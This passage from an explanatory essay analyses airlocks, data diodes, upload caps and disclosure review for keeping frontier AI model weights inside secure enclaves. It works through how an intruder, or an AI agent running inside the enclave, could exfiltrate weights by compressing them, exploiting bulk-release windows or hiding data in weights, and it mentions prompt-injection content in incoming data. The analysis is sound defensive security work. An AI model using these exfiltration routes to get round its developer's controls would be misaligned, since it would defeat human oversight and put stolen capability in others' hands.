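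Later work found a gap in the definition. Van der Meyden (2007), in *A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference*, set out stricter versions in which an intermediary can pass on only what it was permitted to know. The difference can matter when two machines each check files from a different sender. Under Haigh and Young's definition, the far side may learn which sender acted first, although neither machine could have known. Van der Meyden (2015) showed that Rushby's method of proof fits one of the stricter versions exactly.

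Engineers can now apply this theory to working software. Zhang (2026), in *Verifying Type Soundness for Nontransitive Information Flow Security*, notes that Murray and colleagues produced a machine-checked proof that the program code of seL4, a small operating-system core, satisfies a form of intransitive noninterference. Reiner argued for a physical switch in 2000, when the alternative was an ordinary operating system that nobody had proved correct. The seL4 proof weakens that argument but does not remove it, because a proof about software holds only if the hardware behaves as assumed.

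Zhang's proof concerns a stricter rule, under which information may reach an intermediary but go no further. This rule would suit material that outsiders send to the chamber for inspection and that must never influence the enclave, but not a release, which has to pass through the chamber to the outside.

### What an intruder loses

An intruder usually works by trial and error, sending a command, reading the answer and deciding what to try next. Each of these round trips takes a fraction of a second over an open connection, but a chamber makes the intruder wait for the doors. If an intrusion needs n round trips and the chamber allows r per day, the intrusion takes n/r days.

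| Round trips allowed | Intrusion needing 10 | Intrusion needing 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One a second | 10 seconds | 17 minutes |
| One a minute | 10 minutes | 17 hours |
| One an hour | 10 hours | 42 days |
| One a day | 10 days | 2.7 years |

So the benefit of exclusion comes almost entirely from running the chamber slowly. At one round trip a second, the delay would hardly hinder an intruder working overnight. At one a day, staff would have years to notice the intruder, fix the flaw or change the passwords, and the model in the enclave would probably be obsolete before the theft was complete. The e-Gap had to be fast enough for web browsing, so it can't have gained much from delay. It did break the TCP/IP connection, but it did so by stripping the headers, which a proxy also does.

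An attacker can reduce the number of round trips by planning ahead. For example, staff may carry malicious software to an isolated computer on removable media such as a memory stick. The exclusion rule holds because the stick is in only one computer at a time, but the stick still carries the software and its instructions across. If the software runs when someone opens a file on the isolated side, it has needed no round trips.

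Staff who carry media between computers are in effect operating a slow chamber by hand. *The Risk of Air Gaps* (2009) describes isolated systems for tax and customs data, where somebody had to move a tape or unplug one cable and plug in another. It also suggests that such systems may have back channels, such as email links or automated transfers, which would let an intruder bypass the slow route. *A Better Air Gap* describes an air gap as a manually operated firewall whose operator inspects everything that crosses. People are unlikely to spot malicious code by looking at a file, so in practice software does the inspecting.

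Still, software sent in this way has to work without guidance. If the isolated computer is set up differently from what the attacker expected, the program can save a description of what it found to the stick, but someone has to carry the stick back before the attacker can respond. If staff make the trip once a week, each correction takes a week.

This hinders an attacker who improvises more than one who can prepare. An attacker at the SL5 level could afford to build a copy of the enclave's systems and rehearse. An AI agent small enough to fit through the chamber might also make many of the decisions inside the enclave that would otherwise need a round trip. Once a program running inside has found the weights, it can send them out without any back-and-forth, and the limit becomes how much data the chamber can carry.

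### One-way diodes and part-time vaults

Two other arrangements resemble an interlock but restrict different things. One is a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. *All Data Diodes Are Not Equal* (Menoher, 2013), written for a company that sells them, describes the simplest version as a serial cable with the return wire cut. When hardware enforces the direction, no software on either side can send a message back.

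The sender therefore gets no confirmation that anything arrived. It can send the same data more than once, add codes that let the receiver reconstruct missing parts, or send slowly enough for the receiver to keep up. The receiver can use sequence numbers to detect gaps, but it can't request retransmission. Menoher distinguishes diodes from data pumps, which have a buffer memory and allow a return signal for coordination. Menoher also cites critics who reject pumps, arguing that a secure link must not pass even one bit backwards.

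A diode can connect both sides continuously, which an interlock forbids, but it allows no round trips, however long an intruder waits. The e-Gap had a mode with a similar aim, in which a physical key restricted the switch to inbound or outbound traffic.

A diode pointing into the enclave lets training data in and nothing out, which protects the weights but prevents their release. If the diode points outward, nobody outside can send commands through it, but a program already inside can send the weights out continuously. An enclave that needs traffic both ways could install one diode in each direction, but an intruder can then send commands in through one and get data out through the other.

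A backup vault is a store of spare copies that a company connects to its main network only while copying in new data. If that takes an hour a day, an intruder on the main network can't reach the vault for the other 23. But the vault has only one door and no chamber in front of it, so it has a live connection to the main network whenever the door is open.

A direct encrypted link to a serving site, switched on only for releases, would be the same arrangement. Copying a model of several terabytes might take hours. An intruder at the serving site who had found a flaw at the enclave's end would need far less time to exploit it. An attack requiring 1,000 round trips, at a tenth of a second each, would take less than two minutes.

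## How much data an interlock lets through

A chamber with two interlocked doors lets data out in batches, so the size and number of the batches limit how fast a thief can work. If the chamber holds C bytes and completes n cycles a day, at most C × n bytes can leave in a day. A model of W bytes therefore takes at least this long to get out:

W ÷ (C × n) days

The same bound keeps a space station from losing more than one chamberful of air per cycle. But the station's air runs out as it escapes, whereas copying weights out of the enclave leaves the originals inside, and a program there can refill the chamber as soon as the inner door opens.

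### What a fast switch lets out

A model with 2 trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up 2 terabytes. If a switch like the e-Gap, whose memory connects to only one side at a time, moves an average of 100 megabits a second, it passes about 1.08 terabytes a day. The whole model then crosses in about 44 hours without both doors ever being open at once. Brown and Mazeika report in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* that weights can be compressed by up to 16 times with little loss. At one bit per weight, the example model shrinks to 250 gigabytes and crosses in under six hours.

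| Data allowed out per day | 2 TB, as stored | 250 GB, compressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.08 TB (100 megabits a second) | 44 hours | Under 6 hours |
| 100 GB | 20 days | 2.5 days |
| 10 GB | 200 days | 25 days |
| 1 GB | 5.5 years | 250 days |

These times depend on the product of C and n. Exclusion doesn't affect them, since an ordinary cable with the same daily limit would give the same figures. A one-gigabyte chamber that opens once a day lets out as much data as a one-megabyte chamber that opens a thousand times a day, although the smaller chamber gives an intruder a thousand chances a day to see what happened and adjust. The interlock protects the weights very little unless the chamber is small or the cycle is slow.

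A developer can base the daily limit on how long its staff need to notice a theft and stop it. If they need 30 days, the limit has to stay below about 8.3 gigabytes a day, or the whole compressed copy could get out first. Faster detection would allow a higher limit.

### The 2024 proposal for upload limits

A developer can impose such a limit without building a chamber. An outbound cap restricts how much data can leave a set of machines in a given time, ideally through hardware that no software can override. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 blog post by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues in detail for putting such a cap on the servers that answer customers.

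Greenblatt started from the fact that model weights are much larger than most secrets, such as emails or source code, which can be sent out in a moment. If the servers sent out less data over a model's whole working life than the weights contain, an attacker who controlled every server could not get the weights out over the network.

To judge whether this was realistic, Greenblatt compared the number of tokens a model generates with its number of weights. Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb for efficient training, calls for about 20 training tokens per weight. A developer who expected customers to use a model for vastly more tokens than that would do better to spend more on training. Many of the tokens a model handles are in customers' prompts, which the servers don't have to send back. Greenblatt concluded that a developer's best model might generate about as many tokens as it has weights,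 and that its total output would probably not exceed its size by more than a few orders of magnitude.

The post applied this to a hypothetical future model of 100 terabytes that writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, or 800 trillion tokens in all. If the servers could compress the books to 0.1 bits per token, they would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the model. At one bit per token they would take up 100 terabytes, the same as the model, so the scheme depends heavily on compression. In a small experiment for the post, Fabien Roger got below one bit per token but thought 0.1 unlikely without further measures.

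Greenblatt, who said he had no expertise in security, gave about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to break in physically, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

Later estimates are less favourable. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 blog post that builds on Greenblatt's, guesses that OpenAI sends out about one terabyte of text a day. The guess starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. The post counts two bytes per token and half of the tokens as output, and assumes that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter. Those inputs give four terabytes a day, but the post contains an arithmetic error. The post also assumes that a leading model is about one terabyte. A cap that lets all the customers' text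 through would then let the whole model out in a day at the post's figure, or in six hours at the corrected one. A reader's reply estimates the same range, 1 to 10 terabytes, for a data centre's daily output and for the weights.

These numbers are rough, but they rule out a lifetime limit for a popular public model, because its customers would receive hundreds of times the model's size in text every year. A daily cap would still slow a thief down. To take the model in one day, the thief would have to use the entire allowance. Every customer request would then fail for 24 hours, and another reader asked whether someone wouldn't notice. But the developer has to set the cap above average traffic to allow for peaks in demand, and a thief can use the spare capacity the rest of the time.

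Greenblatt also suggested regularly rearranging the weights in ways that don't change the model's behaviour. Pieces copied in different weeks would then not fit together directly, so the thief would have to do more work or send more data.

### Compressing the replies

A developer can lower the cap by making legitimate traffic smaller. In Greenblatt's scheme, an inner data centre holds the strong model and an outer one serves customers. Both hold copies of the same weak model, whose loss the developer can accept. The inner data centre uses the weak model to compress each reply, and the outer one uses its copy to restore the text.

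The method is called arithmetic coding. The weak model estimates the probability of every possible next token, and the coder uses about −log₂ p bits to encode a token with probability p. A token with a probability of 50% takes one bit, and one with a probability of 99% takes about 0.014 bits. Less data therefore has to leave the enclave when the weak model predicts the strong model's output more accurately.

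In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) sorted real conversations between people and chatbots by topic and, for ten of the topics, trained a separate small add-on to the open model Mistral-7B. The open model alone compressed replies to 0.18 of their original size, and the right add-on reduced this to 0.09. When software chose the add-on based on the customer's prompt, the figure was 0.10.

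They also let the strong model rewrite its answers as briefly as possible before compressing them. On problems from a mathematics competition, this reduced the compressed size from 0.073 to 0.039 of the original. Customers get different wording, which matters less for a chatbot's answer than for a document somebody needs word for word.

If customers receive one terabyte of text a day and the developer sets the cap at exactly what the compressed text needs, the time to send out a one-terabyte model grows in proportion:

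| What the servers send | Size relative to the full text | Days to send a 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 1 | 1 |
| Text compressed with a general model | 0.18 | 5.6 |
| Text compressed with a model tuned to the topic | 0.09 | 11 |
| Brief rewrites of mathematics answers, compressed | 0.039 | 26 |

The last column assumes that the thief sends the weights at full size. If the thief can shrink them eightfold, as in the example of the 2-terabyte model, the 11 days fall to about 33 hours. Compressing the replies therefore roughly cancels out the thief's gain from compressing the weights, and the developer is little better off than under the original one-day estimate.

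The paper's title refers to a more extreme method, based on Twenty Questions. Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. Opus, a much stronger model, answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. Opus can work out the questions by running Haiku itself, so only the ten one-bit answers have to leave the inner data centre. Among problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus could solve, this corrected 23% to 72% of the answers on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. According to an estimate in the blog post, a one-terabyte model would take 250 days to leave if the method worked every time.

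The evidence for this method is much weaker than for ordinary compression. As a control, Rinberg and colleagues let Haiku answer its own questions, which requires no data from Opus. On a set of school mathematics problems, Haiku corrected 19% of its mistakes on its own and 23% with Opus's answers. The 72% comes from only 12 problems in number theory, and Haiku corrected 67% of those on its own. Opus also had the correct solutions when it answered, which it would not have for a real customer's question.

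Arithmetic coding also requires both sides to compute exactly the same probabilities, but the same model can give slightly different numbers on different hardware. One small mismatch can garble the rest of a reply.

### One reply for each request

A cap limits how much data the servers send out in total but doesn't restrict when or to whom they send it. In Greenblatt's scheme, the outer data centre gives each query an identification number, and the inner one returns the number with its reply. This saves bandwidth because the reply doesn't have to repeat the prompt.

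A developer could turn the number into a security rule. A gateway outside the servers would keep a list of open requests, accept one reply to each and discard anything that matches no request. The airlock's outer door would then open for outgoing data only after a request had come in, so a program inside the enclave could not send data without one. If the gateway also limits each reply to L bytes and q requests arrive in a day, at most q × L bytes can leave that day. For a million requests and 10 kilobytes per reply, the limit is 10 gigabytes.

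The interlock rule can't replace the cap, because anyone can send requests to a public service, and the total data let through grows with the number of requests. The rule also doesn't check whether a reply is what the model would have produced on an uncompromised server. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes such a check, which limits how much other information a compromised server could send in its replies.

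### Anthropic's controls and the SL5 draft

Anthropic announced its first limits on outbound data in May 2025, as part of the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3 (which does not correspond to RAND's SL3). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) called the limits preliminary and more experimental than the other new controls. To introduce them, staff had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why, which helped them detect intrusions. The company expected to eventually set the limits so low that even an attacker who had taken over much of its network would struggle to remove a model unnoticed. It also saw the limits as preparation for air-gapping the weights, should that become necessary.

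In February 2026, Anthropic listed the limits first among ten notable security controls. It said they applied at the network level and would make stealing "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. A later Anthropic risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview repeats this description.

The limits were still among the ten controls in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary of a 186-page document. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits have exceptions. Anthropic's descriptions of the limits also give no rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

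Anthropic designed these protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop states that target the company with newly discovered flaws, or insiders who can get access to systems that process the weights. They therefore don't cover the attackers at SL4 and SL5 on RAND's scale, whom the August report said no leading developer could yet stop.

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues is written with those attackers in mind. It builds on a NIST catalogue of security controls. One control, SC-7(10), requires organisations to prevent exfiltration (the unauthorised removal of data) and to test periodically whether they succeed. The draft also requires hardware to limit how fast data can leave a weight enclave. Even if monitoring missed a theft or an intruder tampered with software, the hardware would still hold the rate to a known maximum.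 Each organisation sets that maximum according to the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

The draft states that this works only if the models are "substantially larger than required outputs". Otherwise the organisation needs other controls. By the blog post's estimates, a popular public service sends out at least one model's worth of text every day, so it fails this condition. The draft is mainly about a different case, a company that uses its best models to automate its own AI research. The draft's SL5 network is for internal use and has no connection to the public, so much less text needs to leave the enclave.

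Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce that amount further. An organisation can place systems that use a lot of data inside the enclave, send out summaries instead of full results, and remove the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The strongest model could also write only the plan for an experiment and leave less capable models outside the enclave to carry it out.

Even a strict cap protects only large files. The blog post describes a company that runs a public model with a small private add-on of about 100 megabytes. If the company's normal traffic is one gigabyte a day, a cap that allows that traffic would let the add-on out in 2.4 hours. Passwords, encryption keys and research ideas are even smaller than the add-on.

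### When the weights are the approved cargo

Everything so far assumes that the weights should stay in the enclave. When a developer releases a model, the weights have to leave, and a cap strict enough to stop a thief also stops the release. At one gigabyte a day, the 2-terabyte model would take about five and a half years to reach its first serving site.

So the developer has to bypass the cap. It can raise the limit for the occasion, switch on a faster link or, as the SL5 draft requires for large transfers between enclaves, carry the file on encrypted media. If R is the daily cap and B the total size of the approved bulk transfers, the most that can leave in T days is:

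R × T + B

At one gigabyte a day, the first term takes 250 days to reach the size of the compressed model. A single release adds 2,000 gigabytes to B, enough for eight compressed copies. A device that only counts bytes would accept any 2,000 gigabytes, whether the approved file or a stolen checkpoint. If the developer opens a link of 10 gigabits a second for an hour, the release takes 27 minutes, which leaves enough time to send a second full copy.

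The cap therefore guards against theft between transfers but not during one. During a transfer, protection depends on checking that the file is the approved one and that only the intended recipient can use it. A filter that passes only one exact file would keep a thief from swapping in another, but it can't stop the approved file from going to the wrong place.

Greenblatt proposed keeping the bulk transfer off the network. A developer could train a model in one data centre with extremely strict upload limits, then physically carry the weights to another that serves customers. Neither site would have to lift its limits, but the people and devices carrying the weights would have to be trustworthy.

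This suits a few releases a year better than it suits training. Sites that train one model together normally exchange updates continually over a network, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible under their cap. They mention, as a speculative alternative, letting each site work alone for a day and then exchanging the updates on physical media. Frequent exceptions would reduce the share of the year in which the cap protects the weights.

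The cap at a serving site has to be loose enough for all the customers' text. A limit of one gigabyte a day around the enclave does not protect a copy of the weights at a serving site with a limit of one terabyte a day. A thief would target the serving site unless the developer controls it more tightly in some other way.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation trains an imitation model on a strong model's answers. It gets around every door and cap because customers are supposed to receive those answers. The imitation is usually less capable than the original, but it can run anywhere, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that it is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

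According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it collects about 10,000 or more transcripts and they produce a real improvement in areas such as programming, hacking or biology. If each transcript has 10,000 tokens of four bytes each, 10,000 transcripts take up 400 megabytes. A cap of one gigabyte a day would let them all through in under ten hours, and each would match a legitimate request.

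Anthropic's defence is to make the answers less useful for training. It shows customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and for Claude Fable 5 it also used a smaller model to shorten the remarks that the larger one makes between steps of a task. Models that the company trained on the resulting transcripts improved clearly less at programming and hacking, but results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. The SL5 draft's suggestion of removing a model's reasoning to save bandwidth would also give an imitator less to learn from.

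Anthropic expects that as it makes distillation harder and checks customers more closely, stealing the weights will become more attractive by comparison.

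## What it would mean to equalise the chamber

Equalisation changes what passes through the chamber, as when steam sterilises a laboratory's waste before the clean-side door opens. The exclusion rule and an outbound cap both leave a file's contents unchanged. The designer of a chamber for files has to decide which property of a file should change, and whether anything can change it.

### Hazard, limit and use

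Let h(x) be the harm that file x could do if the wrong person got it. Let L be the most harmful file that the far side can safely hold, which depends on how well someone guards it. Let u(x) be how useful the file is to its recipients, who need at least U. To equalise the file, a process in the chamber has to turn x into some y such that:

h(y) ≤ L and u(y) ≥ U

Steam makes a surgeon's scalpel safe without making it useless, because it kills the microbes and leaves the steel sharp. Deleting a file prevents it from doing harm, but also leaves nothing to use. An equalising process can work only if it can separate the harmful part from the useful part.

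Hospitals, universities and statistical offices already do this with results from sensitive data. A trusted research environment is a closed computing environment where approved researchers analyse such data, and results leave only after review. The two sides differ in the risk of disclosing something about an identifiable person. Researchers may work with individual records inside the environment, but anyone outside may read what they publish.

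Suppose a researcher counts the cases of a rare disease in each village, and one village has a single case. Neighbours could work out who the patient is. If the researcher merges that village with several others, the table still shows where the disease is common but no longer points to one person. Statisticians call this statistical disclosure control. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) describes reviewing statistical results before release as established practice, and reviewing trained models as recent.

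### Microsoft's airlock for research data

Microsoft publishes a design for trusted research environments on its Azure cloud service, and calls the gate for files the Airlock. (The UK medicines regulator's "AI Airlock" is something else, a programme for testing medical AI.) Microsoft's *Airlock* sets out ten states that a request can be in:

| State | What it means |
|---|---|
| Draft | The researcher has opened a request and can upload one file, which may be a compressed folder |
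| Submitted | The researcher has handed the file over, and a security scan starts if the operator has switched scanning on |
| In-Review | The scan found nothing, or there was no scan, and the file is waiting for a person |
| Approval In-progress | The reviewer has said yes and the file is moving |
| Approved | The file has reached its destination |
| Rejection In-progress | The reviewer has said no and the file is moving |
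| Rejected | The request has ended without a release |
| Blocking In-progress | The scan found a problem and the file is moving to quarantine |
| Blocked By Scan | The file is in quarantine and the request has ended |
| Cancelled | The researcher, the workspace's owner or an administrator has withdrawn the request |

For an export, the software creates a container on the workspace's internal network for that request alone and gives the researcher a link to it. When the researcher submits the file, the software moves it to another store on the same network. The reviewer, whom Microsoft calls the Airlock Manager, gets a read-only link and examines the file with whatever tools the workspace has. If the reviewer approves the file, the software moves it to a store that the researcher can reach from the internet. Rejected and blocked files go to two other internal stores. Imports move in the opposite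 direction through five matching stores.

This airlock has no interlock. Each store always stays on its own side, and only the software that moves files accesses both. The researcher never writes to the store that outsiders read, so the layout avoids the weakness of a single shared memory identified by Rushby's theory. Moving the file on submission also makes it harder for a researcher to replace it after the review.

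The design depends heavily on how each operator sets it up. Scanning is optional. Microsoft at first planned to make the workspace's owner the reviewer, who might not be independent of the research. Microsoft's user guide, *Importing and exporting data with Airlock*, says that an automated workflow can approve or reject requests in place of a person. It also says that the system deletes rejected imports, whereas the design document includes a store for them. If an operator turned scanning off and automated the approval, any file the workflow accepted would pass through without a scan or human review.

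The Airlock holds and checks the file but doesn't change it. A reviewer who sees the village with one case rejects the request and explains why. The researcher then does the equalising inside the workspace, by merging the villages, and submits a new file. The outcome is the same as if the equalising had happened in the Airlock, as long as the reviewer can recognise the hazard, which is feasible for a table of a few hundred numbers.

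### Why weights can carry training data

A reviewer can't read a trained model in the same way. *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)* (Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 14 research environments in the UK and six elsewhere. None of the environments had mature tools or procedures for checking models. They relied partly on manual checks that the researchers thought were probably inadequate. Many of the staff who check results have little experience of machine learning.

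Some models contain training data in plain form. A *k*-nearest neighbours model makes a prediction for a new patient by finding the most similar patients in its training set, so its file has to include the training records. A support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two groups, keeps the records closest to the boundary. Jefferson and colleagues worried that a well-meaning researcher might export such a model without knowing this. A model file can also hold the names of the variables and the state of the optimiser.

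Neural networks, including large language models, don't need to store their training records, but training can fit the weights so closely to particular records that traces of them remain. This is called overfitting. In a *membership inference* attack, someone who already has a person's record tests whether it was in the training set, relying on models often being more confident about examples they were trained on. If every patient in that set had the same illness, a positive result reveals the person's diagnosis. In a *model inversion* or *attribute inference* attack, the attacker uses known facts about a person and the model's prediction for them to infer a missing fact. Matt Fredrikson and colleagues showed that a model for predicting drug doses could leak sensitive information in this way.

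Avoiding overfitting helps but is not enough. Jefferson and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Carlini and others, who recovered training examples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, even though the model was not overfitted.

*Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that when a diagnostic model has been trained on a patient's records, its later predictions for that patient shift towards the state of health in those records. A woman whose earlier scan was clear could be more likely to get a clear result again, even if she has since developed cancer. For patients whose health had not changed, the same effect made the models look more accurate than they were. Hospitals often use such models on the people whose data trained them. Germany's breast screening programme, for instance, uses a model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the population it screens.

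A researcher could also hide data in a model on purpose. Jefferson and colleagues note that the usual checks are meant for small outputs such as tables and graphs, which have little room for hidden data. But in a model with a billion weights, overwriting the last binary digit of each weight would store 125 megabytes, enough for 125,000 records of a kilobyte each, and would barely affect the model's predictions.

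Can anyone remove the personal data and keep the model useful? Jefferson and colleagues point out that a model has to retain some aspects of its training data to work at all. It mainly needs patterns that hold across many people, however, and the danger comes mainly from details about one. *Differential privacy* is a way of training that limits those details by adding random noise. Take any two training sets, D and D′, that differ by one person's record. The training method M satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible models:

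P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

With ε at 0.1, including someone's record can make any outcome at most about 1.11 times as likely. With ε at 1, the limit is about 2.72 times. A smaller ε protects people better but requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate. Differential privacy is a real case of equalisation because it changes the model but keeps most of its usefulness. However, it has to be applied during training, long before the model reaches the airlock.

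### What SACRO-ML tests before release

GRAIMATTER, a British research project, recommended that a research environment's staff check every model before it leaves. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) presents SACRO-ML, free software for these checks.

Its first part works before training, wrapping common types of model and warning researchers who choose risky settings. A decision tree, for example, uses a series of questions to sort patients into final groups called leaves. A widely used software library allows a leaf to contain one patient by default, so part of the tree may describe a single person. The environment's staff set their own minimum leaf size in a file that researchers can't edit. The software also uses differentially private training where it is available, and detects when someone has changed a setting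 without retraining the model. Early warnings save researchers from paying to train a large model that staff will refuse to release.

After training, SACRO-ML attacks the model. One attack is LiRA, short for *likelihood ratio attack*. The attacker trains many similar models, some with a given person's record and some without, and notes how confident each is about that record. If c is the confidence of the model under test, the attacker calculates:

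Λ = P(c if the record was in training) ÷ P(c if it was not)

A ratio of 20 means that a confidence of c is 20 times as likely if the record was in the training set as if it was not. The attacker learns almost nothing from a ratio near 1.

Smith and colleagues also include a test that deliberately favours the attacker. It gives the attacker the model's outputs for the real training records and for records kept out of training, labelled to show which are which. No outsider would have that information. The test is meant to estimate the worst that anyone could do, because staff can't control which attacks people invent after a release.

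For attribute inference, the software removes one fact from a record, tries every possible value and picks the one that makes the model most confident. It then compares how often that guess is right for people in the training set and for people outside it. If the guesses are right for 30% of people in the set and 20% of people outside it, the ratio is 1.5, and any ratio above 1 counts as a leak. A good medical model helps people guess facts about patients it was never trained on, and Smith and colleagues don't count that as a breach of privacy.

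They also warn against judging a model by the attacker's average success. Suppose an attack guesses membership for 10,000 people, half of whom were in the training set, and is right 51% of the time. It could reach that harmless-looking average by determining membership with certainty for 200 people and guessing at random for the other 9,800.

SACRO-ML gives staff a report, but they still have to decide whether the risk is acceptable. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* notes that there is no agreed standard for that decision. SACRO-ML's attacks also work from a model's predictions, so they would not reveal records that a researcher had hidden in the last digits of the weights.

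### A one-way door at UK LLC

The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC) runs a research environment with data from studies that follow the same people for years. It deals with the problem by letting models in but never letting them out. Under its policy, last revised in December 2025 (UK LLC, 2025), researchers may ask to bring in a ready-made model or one of their own. They must name the model, link to where it is hosted and explain how they will use it. They may not bring in extra data with it, even synthetic data.

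UK LLC does not let any model leave "under any circumstances", whatever its type or purpose, because participants' data might be embedded in the weights. The ban covers simple models with a few dozen weights as well as neural networks with billions, and it includes models that contained no personal data when they entered. UK LLC acknowledges that researchers may want to test their models on outside data or use them in clinics, but encourages them to share their code with others in the environment instead. It says the policy is still evolving.

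NHS England, which ran the health service's national data systems, kept a much larger model inside its secure environment in the same way. King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (May 2025) announced the project, called Foresight. Researchers there and at University College London were training a model to predict what would happen next in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes data on 57 million people and over 10 billion events, such as admissions, diagnoses and vaccinations, between November 2018 and December 2023. NHS England had removed direct identifiers such as names. Amazon and the software company Databricks supplied the computing power but had no access to the data or the model, both of which had to stay in the secure environment.

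The project stopped within a month of the announcement because of a complaint about the use of its training data, not about the exit. According to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), a joint committee of two doctors' organisations said nobody had told it that records collected from family doctors for Covid-19 research were being used to train an AI model. NHS England agreed to pause the work while its data protection officer reviewed it. NHS England also said that results could leave only after a member of NHS staff had checked that they did not identify anyone.

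Reviewers have apparently never applied that check to Foresight. *The Adolescent Health Study*, by medConfidential, a campaign group fiercely critical of the project, says the work was still paused in 2026. It quotes a paper posted in August, in which the researchers state that they had trained several versions of the model and tested its predictions but had not yet asked to export even the summary results. Foresight therefore provides no evidence on whether reviewers could make a model of that size safe to release, but it does show that an airlock at the exit can't settle whether anyone should have used the data.

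medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that researchers should test such models inside and release only what they learn. Its example is the finding that the drug dexamethasone helps certain groups of patients. Reviewers can read, compare and challenge that finding, but not a file of many gigabytes that may include patient data. An AI developer could likewise keep its weights in the enclave and send out only answers, though the volume of text from a popular public model would make this difficult.

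### Poison in incoming training data

Equalisation looks more promising for data entering the enclave. The hazard is *adversarial content*, which includes poisoned training data and text that tricks a model into ignoring its instructions. Such content is useless to the developer, and a training set is large enough that losing a few good documents along with the bad does no harm. A perfect filter would therefore meet both conditions.

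The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires a chamber for this purpose, a staging area physically separate from the internal systems where all data from outside must wait while software screens it. The transfer mechanism must make it impossible to skip the screening. Data that fails goes into quarantine. The rule covers training text, prompts, program code, images, audio and test questions, because a model may take in any of them. It also covers code written to fool the AI systems that review code.

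People look only at what the software has flagged or could not process. They may review all of it or a sample large enough to show how well the detection works. The draft allows sampling because a full review could take too long. A training set of 12.5 trillion tokens, the size reported for Motif 3, would make 12.5 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. If the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would have 12.5 million documents to read. At a minute each, that is about 100 years of work for one person.

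A document that the software passes may go in without anyone reading it, so protection depends on the software. Thiergart and colleagues admit that robust detection "remains an open research problem" and that the best available defences are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. They list detection among the draft's main open questions and ask organisations to pay for research, though they are not sure it will succeed.

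A steriliser avoids this problem by treating the whole load. The draft includes no treatment that would make every document harmless in that way. Until there is one, the staging area can keep unscreened data away from the enclave's systems, but the data it lets through may not be clean.

### Why capability can't come out in the chamber

An AI developer's model may also carry personal data, and the developer could test for it with attacks like those in SACRO-ML. But a thief who takes frontier weights, the weights of one of the most capable models, mostly wants what the model can do. That leads to an argument against equalising them:

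1. To equalise a file, a process has to remove the hazard and leave what the recipient needs.
2. The hazard of frontier weights is the model's capability, because that is what a thief could use.
3. A serving site needs the weights for the same capability.
4. So no process in the chamber can make the weights safe to lose and still worth delivering.

In a health model, harm comes largely from the details of individuals, while usefulness comes largely from patterns across many people. In a frontier model, harm and usefulness rise together, and any change that makes h(y) small enough for a weakly guarded site also makes u(y) too small for its customers. Encryption only postpones the hazard until the serving site decrypts the file.

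The argument is weakest in claiming that the same capabilities make the weights both dangerous and useful. Few customers need help to design a pathogen or break into a power company's network. If a developer could remove only those abilities, the weights would be less dangerous to lose and nearly as useful.

Moonshot tried something like this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, which means the share of tasks it failed doubled. But its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the 57.5 points the new model would otherwise have gained.

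Much of the remaining skill presumably comes from ordinary programming ability, which Moonshot's customers want. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same knowledge whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it, so removing more of the skill would probably have made the model worse at writing and checking code.

A thief could also restore some of the removed knowledge by training the stolen model on the ample public material about hacking, which costs far less than building a new model. Since this model's weights are public, anyone can try such retraining without stealing them.

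The filtering also took place before training, on text. A developer who wants a model without certain abilities has to act when data enters the enclave or during training. Once the finished weights reach the chamber on their way out, a process there could at most retrain them, and staff would then have to repeat the tests they used to approve the original.

Filtering protects least against the attackers the SL5 draft addresses, who would want a model mainly for its ability to automate AI research. A developer can't remove that ability from a model it built for that purpose.

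Removing an ability that customers don't need is still worthwhile, because it reduces the harm a criminal or terrorist could do with a stolen copy, at least without retraining it. But it doesn't make the file safe enough for a poorly protected site.

A developer can go further if it accepts a lower U. The SL5 draft reserves its strictest protection for models above a capability threshold that each organisation sets, and lets less risky models run outside the weight enclaves. The developer could keep its strongest model inside and send a weaker one to the serving sites. This is as close to equalisation as weights allow, but, as the argument predicts, customers don't get the strongest model.

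### Raising the destination to the enclave's level

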